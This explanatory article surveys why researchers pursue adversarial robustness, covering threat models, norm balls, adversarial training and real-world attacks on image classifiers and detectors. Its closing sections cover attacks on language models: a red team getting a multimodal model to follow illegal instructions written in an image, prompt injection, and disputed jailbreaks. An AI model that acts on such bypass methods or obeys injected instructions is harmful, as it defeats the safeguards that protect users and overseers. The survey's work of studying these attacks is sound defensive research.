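# Why researchers want adversarial robustness: security, safety, local sensitivity and semantic generalisation

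## What worst-case robustness is, and the reasons given for wanting it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone picks or alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pig" or "airliner" for a photograph, or "harmless" or "malware" for a file. Developers fit a classifier to labelled examples and then measure its test accuracy, the share of fresh examples it gets right. They normally draw the fresh examples from the same source as the training examples, independently of one another. According to Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, models began to reach human-level scores on several such tests in about 2013.

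Test accuracy is an average, so it can hide inputs on which a model fails. In their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise at 0.005 of its full strength, the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. The noise looks random, but an algorithm uses the model's parameters to calculate how to change each pixel to increase the error.

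An attack can make a network misclassify nearly all of a test set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that correctly classified 99.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. When they applied a one-step attack to each image, the network's accuracy fell to 6.4%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to many small changes adding up. A model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every value by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by that amount times the number of values times the average size of a weight. An image has thousands of values, so shifts that are individually too small to see can together change the output a lot. Random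 noise of the same size usually has little effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum cancel out.

### Which inputs count

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to cause a model to make a mistake. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) popularised a definition along these lines, and Goodfellow, who coined the term, defends its breadth. The input need not be altered slightly, or at all. Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts, because he took it while looking for a setting that would fool a leading vision model, which tagged it only as "material". Mistakes are judged against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people fall for optical illusions too. The input only has to be intended to fool the model, because if it had to succeed, the error rate on adversarial examples would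 always be 100%. Official usage is narrower. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample.

To score a model, researchers must choose which altered versions of an input it has to handle, called the input's perturbation set. The set might contain rotated copies of a picture, or rewritten versions of a malicious program that still work. By far the most studied choice is the norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance, epsilon, of the original. For images, the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. A digital photograph commonly stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an epsilon of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues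 (2026), in *Position*, give this limit as their example of the field's early, simple setting.

Researchers disagree about the purpose of the ball. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, say it was originally meant to keep changes invisible to people. Goodfellow calls that a common misconception and offers a more practical reason. Every altered image needs a correct label, and hiring people to label them is slow and expensive. If an image stays close enough to one with a known label, it can be given the same label. On that view, epsilon should be as large as it can be without changing the class. Mądry and colleagues note that epsilon has an upper limit, because an adversary who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

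The choice of distance also matters. Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that are 2.83 apart in straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), while a 4 and a noisy copy of the same 4 were 4.8 apart. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include a different digit. The order reverses when distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), with the noisy copy at 0.3 and the nearest image of another class at 0.76. Goodfellow still regards the norm ball as a toy game for basic research, not a description of any real security problem.

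A threat model specifies the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, the three parts that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The adversary's goal may be to cause any mistake or a particular one. For example, an intruder at a door with face recognition has to be mistaken for someone with access, not for another stranger. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the adversary knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the adversary sees only its outputs. Capabilities are how far the adversary can alter the input, usually written as a perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model even from researchers who have no attacker in mind. They argue that without one, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

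### Scoring the worst case

Ordinary training tries to make a model's average loss small on inputs as they naturally come. Adversarial risk puts a search inside that average:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E, with its subscript, is the average over pairs from D. S(x) is the perturbation set of x, and x′ is any member of it. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output for x′ gets further from y, and "max" takes the highest loss over S(x). Mądry and colleagues built their work on this quantity and traced formulas of its type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

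If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the share of inputs whose perturbation set contains at least one version that the model mislabels. For example, suppose a model labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly, but for 40 of those 95 it mislabels some picture inside the norm ball. Its test accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy, the accuracy in the worst case, is 55%. Those 40 photographs count as failures whether the model mislabels one in ten of the pictures in the ball or one in a trillion. Adversarial risk still averages over inputs, so it describes the worst version of a typical input rather than the worst input the model could ever meet.

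A maximum is harder to estimate than an average, which takes only a few hundred or a few thousand samples. For most networks nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so researchers run an attack and report the worst input it finds.

In adversarial training, developers use the same kind of search to find worst-case altered inputs during training, and train the model on them. Mądry and colleagues' version starts from a random point in the norm ball around each training image, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. It then adjusts the network to favour the right label for the altered image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The resulting network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under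 their strongest attack, while ordinary training could reach 95.2% on unaltered images. Later methods have done better, but in 2026 Rando and colleagues still described norm-ball robustness as largely unsolved.

A figure like 45.8% is accuracy under known attacks. It is probably an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, as Mangal and colleagues point out, because a better attack can only lower it. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training with a one-step attack to reduce a network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large epsilon, networks trained this way had no robustness to a multi-step attack. This is why Carlini and colleagues insisted in 2019 on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input in a stated perturbation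 set changes the model's output. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, because a weak method can fail to produce a proof even when no adversarial example exists. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training and one popular certification method lower accuracy, and that formal verification requires heavy computation.

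### Why anyone wants it

Researchers have published several differing lists of reasons for working on adversarial robustness. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, helped write four of these lists, so the differences are not simply a disagreement between rival groups.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues listed three reasons for studying worst-case robustness. The first is that an attacker may profit from a system's errors, as a spammer does when a filter lets spam through. The second is that, even without an attacker, a system's surroundings may be too varied to test by random sampling. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one. The third is to measure progress towards human ability, since a model that beats people on ordinary test images can do no better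 than guessing when the images are altered in ways that would not trouble a person.

Three years later, in the talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini separately listed general-purpose robustness, robustness against worst-case attack and robustness against practical attacks. He added the comment "we still have a chance!" only to the last. He also called for more attacks and defences on working systems.

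In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues give two "primary" reasons for studying robustness. Real adversaries may attack a system, and researchers want to understand its worst-case behaviour even where there may be no adversary. Their example of the second reason is that engineers want a self-driving car to withstand the worst situation even if they do not believe anybody would try to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues place their own attacks on chatbots mostly under this second reason, but add that a malicious user could probably use them.

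Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, also name two reasons, studying real security vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, but say there are "at least" two. They leave out the car without an attacker and the comparison with people. They worry that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they want each paper to state its reason so that readers can judge it accordingly. In their view, a paper about real security may show a clear and immediate harm that nobody can quantify precisely, while a paper about science should pick a formal problem that allows exact comparison, such as the norm ball.

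Other researchers give reasons that are not explicit in these lists. Mangal and colleagues want "conceptual soundness", meaning that a model should rely on features people would accept as grounds for its answer, such as the dog in a photograph rather than the tennis ball beside it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of an image's range, because 8-bit images discard them.

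One can sort these reasons into four goals. The division is only one way of ordering them, and some of the reasons straddle it.

For security, a system should behave correctly when an attacker chooses inputs to profit from its errors. The relevant inputs are all those the attacker can actually produce that still serve their purpose, however large the change.

Safety requires that a system have no harmful failures, however rare, in the situations where it is meant to work, whether or not anyone attacks it. Engineers call this range of situations the operational design domain.

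The local sensitivity goal is that a very small change to the input should not change the output. On this view, if such a change makes a classifier label an image of a pig as an airliner, the error is a defect even if nobody gains from it or is harmed by it.

Semantic generalisation means giving the correct output when the input changes, even greatly, but keeps its meaning. For example, an image classifier that generalises this way recognises a pig in fog or in a child's drawing.

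Practical attacks and real vulnerabilities clearly belong under security, and the car without an attacker belongs under safety. Progress towards human ability belongs under both local sensitivity and semantic generalisation, because people ignore invisible noise and also cope with strange photographs. Goodfellow's family, for example, were unsure when shown the apple in its bag, but their best guess was apple. General-purpose robustness is closest to semantic generalisation. Scientific understanding fits least well, because it is a reason to study models rather than a requirement for how they behave. In practice, researchers who pursue it most often use norm balls, so much of their work measures local sensitivity.

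For each goal, researchers still have to specify who picks the input, which set it comes from, and whether the score measures the worst case, the average or something in between.

| Goal | Who picks the input | From which set | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone who gains from errors | Whatever that person can produce and still profit from | The worst input the attacker can find |
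| Safety | Usually nobody; the surroundings supply it | Situations within the operating conditions | Something between: rare failures, by likelihood and harm |
| Local sensitivity | Nobody in use; a researcher searches on purpose | A small norm ball | The worst input in the ball |
| Semantic generalisation | Nature, or a tester | Versions with the same meaning, for which there is no agreed formula | Often the average over a sample, sometimes the worst |

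The adversarial risk formula fits some of these answers better than others. S(x) can be any set, but taking the maximum assumes that every input arrives in its worst form. Goodfellow considered a case where only some inputs do, and compared an undefended image classifier with a defended one that was less accurate on clean images. If all errors are equally bad, the defended model was better only when adversarial examples made up more than about 7.1% of its inputs.

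## Security: an attacker who chooses the input

Many papers that defend models against small changes to their inputs give security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for attackers who would behave as these papers assume. Well over fifty papers assumed that the attacker receives a random test input, may move it anywhere within a norm ball, and succeeds if the model then gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system. They proposed starting with a real product and someone with a reason to attack it, then working out the rules from there.

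### The rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and assume that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. If the attacker can get what they want more easily without one, research on adversarial examples probably misses something important about the system's security.

The attacker may have white-box or black-box knowledge of the model. A defender can further restrict a black-box attacker by limiting the number of queries, which are inputs the attacker submits to see how the model responds.

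Another rule is whether the attacker can choose the starting input. A spammer who must deliver a particular message has to start from it, but one who only wants to advertise can write anything that gets past the filter. Adversarial risk averages over random starting inputs, which is too optimistic when attackers can choose, because they will start from whichever input is easiest to turn into an error.

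The order of moves also matters. A defender has a significant advantage if the attacker settles on a method first, because the defender can collect examples of what it produces and train a model on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and adapt to it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke many published methods for detecting adversarial examples this way. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this problem, since a detector may work well against a fixed attack but fail against one adapted to it.

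Many real games also repeat. Spammers and filter designers keep responding to each other, so a defence can be worth having even if it will not last. Gilmer and colleagues cite as a good example a filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to cope with deliberately misspelt words. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it addressed a trick that was common among spammers at the time.

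### What the attacker may submit

The action space is the set of inputs the attacker can choose from. Like a perturbation set, it limits the attacker's inputs, but it need not be defined around an original input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of action space.

| Action space | Starting point | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | A version that a person cannot tell from the original |
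| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | Any version with the same content, such as the same recognisable person |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | Anything that looks to a person like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or performs a certain function |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Anything at all |

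Their example of content preservation is a pirated sports stream. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they want the stream to get through and will accept a worse picture as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who posts a compromising photograph to harass a person faces a similar limit, since the victim has to remain recognisable.

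A hypothetical attack with non-suspicious inputs involves a group of people on a site's blocklist. Cameras search for their faces, and guards look out for odd behaviour but do not know everyone on the list. The group can send any member in any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The disguise does not have to resemble the wearer, so measuring its distance from an original makes little sense. If no guards are watching, the attackers are limited only by what they can physically make.

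Spam and malware are familiar examples of content constraints. A spam message has to deliver its advertisement, and a malicious program has to run and do its damage, but the attacker controls everything else. Spammers make images from scratch to get past filters, and skilled malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. Making small changes to a randomly chosen old virus is therefore a poor model of how these attackers work.

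A thief trying to get past the face lock on a stolen phone has the most freedom, because they can hold anything in front of the camera and nobody is there to find it suspicious.

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which an attacker needs indistinguishable perturbations. An attacker may well prefer a change that people overlook, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices, but one who cannot make such a change can make a visible one or start from a different input. Even if such a case existed, a norm ball would describe it poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to see, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual distance measures.

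### The stop sign

In the most common scenario in the papers Gilmer and colleagues reviewed, an attacker makes small changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it and crash. But nothing forces the attacker to keep the changes small. A subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise to make, and it may fail on the car's actual model or when the light or viewing angle changes. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars need to handle missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more errors on ordinary signs. Carlini and colleagues also doubt the motive, because real adversaries may have little to gain financially from harming self-driving cars.

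Some other popular stories have the same weakness. A driver who wants to avoid tickets from traffic cameras can buy a clear spray intended to overexpose photographs of the number plate, and the spray also works when people check the photographs. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine misreads the amount but a person does not, but a clerk who looked at the cheque would then notice the error, so the bank would reverse the payment sooner than if the alteration fooled people too.

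These arguments are about motive and cost, and subtle attacks on signs might still work. The evidence from real cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's vision system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four car models from best-selling brands in the United States in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). Carmakers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so the researchers designed the attacks on public models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, an attack worked 100% of the time against one function of the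 commercial systems.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to memory. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it stores the sign until it has driven past, so an attack that hides the sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only about 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that is not there, because one false detection is enough. An attack with an independent 10% chance of working at each of ten moments would succeed on about 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. A model's error rate under attack can therefore be a poor guide to how often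 the whole system fails.

### Errors that need no alteration

An attacker who is free to choose inputs can submit ordinary, unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works on every defence they surveyed, because all of them made some errors on ordinary test inputs.

Many defences raise the ordinary error rate, which makes the test set attack easier. For example, an attacker who submitted random test images to the network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 would need about 8 tries on average to find an error, compared with about 21 for an ordinarily trained network.

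People already try to fool image classifiers for fun. *Not Hotdog* is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled it and found, among others, a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who took them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning.

The same researchers tested a leading defence against an attacker who only has to preserve the image's content. They imagined someone trying to get an embarrassing photograph past a social media filter, and used handwritten digits in place of photographs. The altered image had to show the original digit clearly, but could otherwise look as odd as the attacker liked. The defence was a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody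 had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts.

In one attack, Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, which they defined as those more than two steps from any bright pixel of the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line at a random angle across the image. The line attack required no knowledge of the model or its training data and produced an error after a median of 6 queries.

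Neither attack refutes Mądry and colleagues, who claimed robustness only within the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated limits, although an attack outside those limits can show that the defence has little practical use, as both do here. Enlarging the ball would not help, because a ball large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits. The experiment covers one defence on a very simple dataset and leaves open whether norm-ball robustness is a necessary first step towards something better.

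### Whether the number of errors matters

Most of the authors concluded from the test set attack that they would presume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on ordinary inputs. They also expected a classifier to be easier to attack if it errs on more of the space of possible inputs.

Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed in a section of the same paper. He argued that the volume errors occupy in the space of possible inputs is usually irrelevant to security. It matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, whether the errors are repeatable, and whether different models share them, since an attacker can then find an error on one model and use it against another. His example is the one-step attack he had helped introduce in 2014, which calculates a particular altered image from each original. According to Goodfellow, these images take up no volume,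 just as a line on a page has no area. Yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker knows exactly how to produce them.

The disagreement affects what researchers should work on. Gilmer and colleagues recommend measuring ordinary error on many kinds of altered image, including kinds that the developers left out of training, before worrying about the worst case. They argue that a model that fails on random lines will also fail against a skilled attacker who can draw lines. This is convincing as a minimum standard, but Goodfellow's example shows that a model can pass a test on random inputs even when an attacker can easily make it fail.

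### One mistake, many uses

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. To keep the attacker's chance at 1% over 100 attempts, the defender would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.01%. A filter that stops 99% of attacks may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Real attempts are often not independent, though. If they are all variations on one trick that the model handles well, they may all fail.

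Once an attacker finds an input that works, they can keep submitting it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives the example of a classifier that mislabels 2% of ordinary images. An attacker allowed to submit 10,000 images needs about 50 tries to find a mistake. If they submit that image every time afterwards, the overall error rate is 99.51%. A lower ordinary error rate would delay the first mistake but would not stop the attacker from repeating it. To keep the overall rate down to 5%, the ordinary rate would have to be about 0.01%. Goodfellow thought that for many tasks no classifier could be that accurate, because too many inputs do not determine a single right answer. He offered the example as a reply to the advice to concentrate on ordinary errors.

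Goodfellow proposed a model that keeps changing after its release. Adding randomness to a fixed model does not solve the problem, because an attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time and keep using it. His simple demonstration was a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when one is repeated. This stops exact repetition, but the attacker could add a little noise each time. An attacker with a full copy of the model could also collect thousands of different inputs that it gets wrong in advance. The classifier would also refuse to answer some honest users, since two people may ask a spam filter about the same email.

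Whether an attacker can keep trying depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Goodfellow compares two cases. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, an intruder who keeps coming back in different patterned glasses is likely to be arrested. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and each failure a 10% chance of arrest, the intruder would get in before being caught only about 9% of the time, even with unlimited patience. Someone spreading fake photographs, however, can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones a detector flags, and circulate one that passes. People may even find that picture more believable because the detector accepted it.

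The guard offers much less protection if the intruder can buy the same face recognition system and search at home for glasses that fool it. Limits on queries are weaker too when inputs that fool a model the attacker owns also fool the target.

### Attackers who know the defence

A deployed model changes little while attackers study it, so researchers judge defences by adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider testing with existing attacks to be of very limited use, because researchers developed and tuned those attacks against earlier defences.

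When a defence seems stronger than it is, the usual reason is that it makes the gradient uninformative. The gradient is calculated from the model's parameters and shows how to change an input to raise the loss fastest. Standard attacks rely on it, so they fail, but the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them another way, for example by submitting inputs and learning from the answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and got around seven of them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three such studies had shown to be weaker than reported. They also warn that a test is incomplete if a defence scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one.

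The problem persists, but adaptive tests can also provide evidence for a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and then reconstruct an image before the classifier sees it. One did well against attacks that used gradients calculated through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks adapted to it. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy.

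Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883. A defender may still keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace after a leak and the attacker cannot work it out from the system's answers. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one received.

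A defender can also overestimate the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban people the first time they try to upload a pornographic image, so it may be unrealistic to assume that the attacker has the site's model and training data. They warn against neglecting simple, likely attacks in order to study an all-knowing opponent.

### What attackers do in practice

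Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of such opponents in a public database of AI incidents and found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these differed from everything in its training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small group of the others and found tricks that people have used for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that this group contained 100 pages and that the tricks included cropping, masking and stretching logos.

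The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would not include a page that someone had optimised until the detector was confident it was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their other case studies suggest why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, some of which do not use machine learning. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system does not respond at once, so a spammer may get no feedback and may not know that a model is involved. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last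 and the third-placed team first, which suggests that saving queries can take a lot of time.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should count the attacker's costs, including human labour. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted labour. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because these are more common. This partly conflicts with the advice of Carlini and colleagues, who see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. A company can reasonably follow both by dealing with common attackers first, without claiming that its defence will stop attackers who know about it.

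In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described systems that give outsiders what they need for a white-box attack, which is the model itself and the ability to submit inputs. For black-box attacks, the figure was 34.6%. Outsiders could submit no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in another 16%. Most of the black-box attacks in the research that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

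Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice, but the mismatch in queries is smaller than it looks. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries. Even a low limit may not stop an attack, since random lines fooled the MNIST defence after a median of 6 tries. The survey covers only the access that respondents knew about, so real exposure may be higher. About a fifth of respondents did not answer the question about queries.

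More recent evidence mostly supports the view that attackers use simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues work in Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's products by imitating attackers. After examining more than 100 products, they report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that could read both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on a picture. Some of their attacks combined several weaknesses, including prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. Because the team chose its own methods, its results are better evidence of which attacks work than of which ones criminals use.

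*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which discusses software that detects intruders on computer networks, also reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to avoid detection. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, not on new observations. It argues that the most practical attacks make simple changes without access to the model or its answers. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine steps such as image compression can also hinder attackers by making adversarial examples much less effective.

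Attackers can search for errors without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers might use trial and error instead, and models them as making random changes to a file and keeping the best result. On this view, an attacker without gradients needs more attempts because gradients point to the most promising changes. A defence that only hides the gradient would not stop such an attacker.

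The lack of known cases is weak evidence that sophisticated attacks do not happen, because few attacks will appear in a database if companies cannot recognise them. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, write that several real AI security incidents have come to light, but that no practical standards exist for reporting and collecting them. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed the manipulation of inputs among the incidents that fall largely outside existing response procedures, with no clear way to detect them or trace who was responsible.

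Attackers' habits could also change if expertise becomes easier to obtain. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published defences without human help. A model that did this reliably would let unskilled attackers run adaptive attacks that now require a specialist. The studies of phishing and spam describe attackers who had to do such work themselves or pay someone for it.

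### A threat model for security

For security, the threat model has to start from what the attacker gains. If a social media site filters out pornographic images, the attacker gains when people see one on the site. The attacker can start from any prohibited picture and change it in any way that leaves it recognisable, including cropping it or adding borders or lines. The site should assume that attackers know how the filter works and will adapt to it. It also has to estimate how many attempts they can make, which depends on how easily they can open new accounts after a ban.

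The attacker's average cost per success is a suitable score for the filter. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At 10 cents per attempt and a 1% chance of success, the average is $10, so someone who values a successful upload at less than that has no reason to try. The site can double the cost by halving the filter's failure rate or by making each attempt twice as expensive, for example with stricter checks on new accounts. If the attacker can reuse a picture that got through, the average cost drops with every repetition, so the site also needs a way to recognise copies.

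The defender can also reduce what an attacker gains. Gilmer and colleagues suggest letting users report pictures that the filter missed, which might make even a weak classifier worth using. For a voice assistant that could obey a command hidden in a television advertisement, they suggest that the device notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

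## Security of language models, where the attacker has no set limits

Someone who uploads a prohibited picture to a social media site can alter it only so far, because it has to stay recognisable. An attacker who types to a language model often has no such limit. Developers forbid these models from producing certain outputs, such as working instructions for a bomb, whatever the request. Many language models also work as agents, using tools to read email, browse the web, run programs and send messages, so an attack on an agent can cause actions as well as text.

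### A rule with no original input

For an image classifier f, an ordinary image x with the correct label y, and a perturbation set S(x), robustness requires

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

For a language model f and a set H of forbidden outputs, it requires

$$f(x') \notin H \quad \text{for every possible input } x'$$

Unlike the ban on harmful answers, the requirement for image classifiers refers to an original input, x. Rando and colleagues attribute this difference to what makes an answer wrong. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so researchers had to keep altered images close to the original. An answer that helps someone build a bomb is a failure whatever the question was, so there is no original input from which to measure distance, and therefore no natural norm ball.

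Researchers can still set an artificial limit. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker can replace. They studied safety detectors, which sort requests into harmful and harmless, and certified them by averaging a detector's verdicts over randomly altered copies of each request. For a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the guarantee covered changes to about two tokens on average. A detector built on a smaller model reached 6.41 tokens, but only against an attacker confined to a set region of the text. Real attackers can rewrite the whole request. A much larger limit would also not make sense, because adding twenty tokens can make a harmful request harmless, and the detector should then change its verdict.

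### Why progress is hard to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress. They examine six areas, including harmful output, prompt injection and the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, and find that most share the same difficulties.

One difficulty is deciding whether an attack has worked. Wrong labels are easy to count, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that contains a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses. People who are not experts also struggle to judge answers, because they cannot tell whether instructions for building a bomb would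 work.

Companies and outside researchers can disagree for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's evidence of having broken the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. The dispute was partly about facts and partly about how useful a text must be before it counts as harmful.

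Researchers also haven't agreed on what the attacker may do. If someone pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness. No general standard excludes such cases. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. Allowing this with an image classifier would be pointless, because the attacker could teach it wrong labels. However, someone who wants dangerous information from a language model may not care if retraining damages its other abilities.

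Strong attacks on language models are hard to find automatically, and the number of possible inputs is only part of the reason. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each, so the norm ball around one image can contain about 10^3,780 pictures. Attacks still search it successfully because the gradient shows how to change the image. Gradients are much less useful for text, which changes one whole token at a time, and there is no formula for harm from which to compute a gradient. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts still find stronger attacks than programs do. Developers therefore cannot generate worst-case inputs for training as they can with images, and mostly train on attacks they already know.

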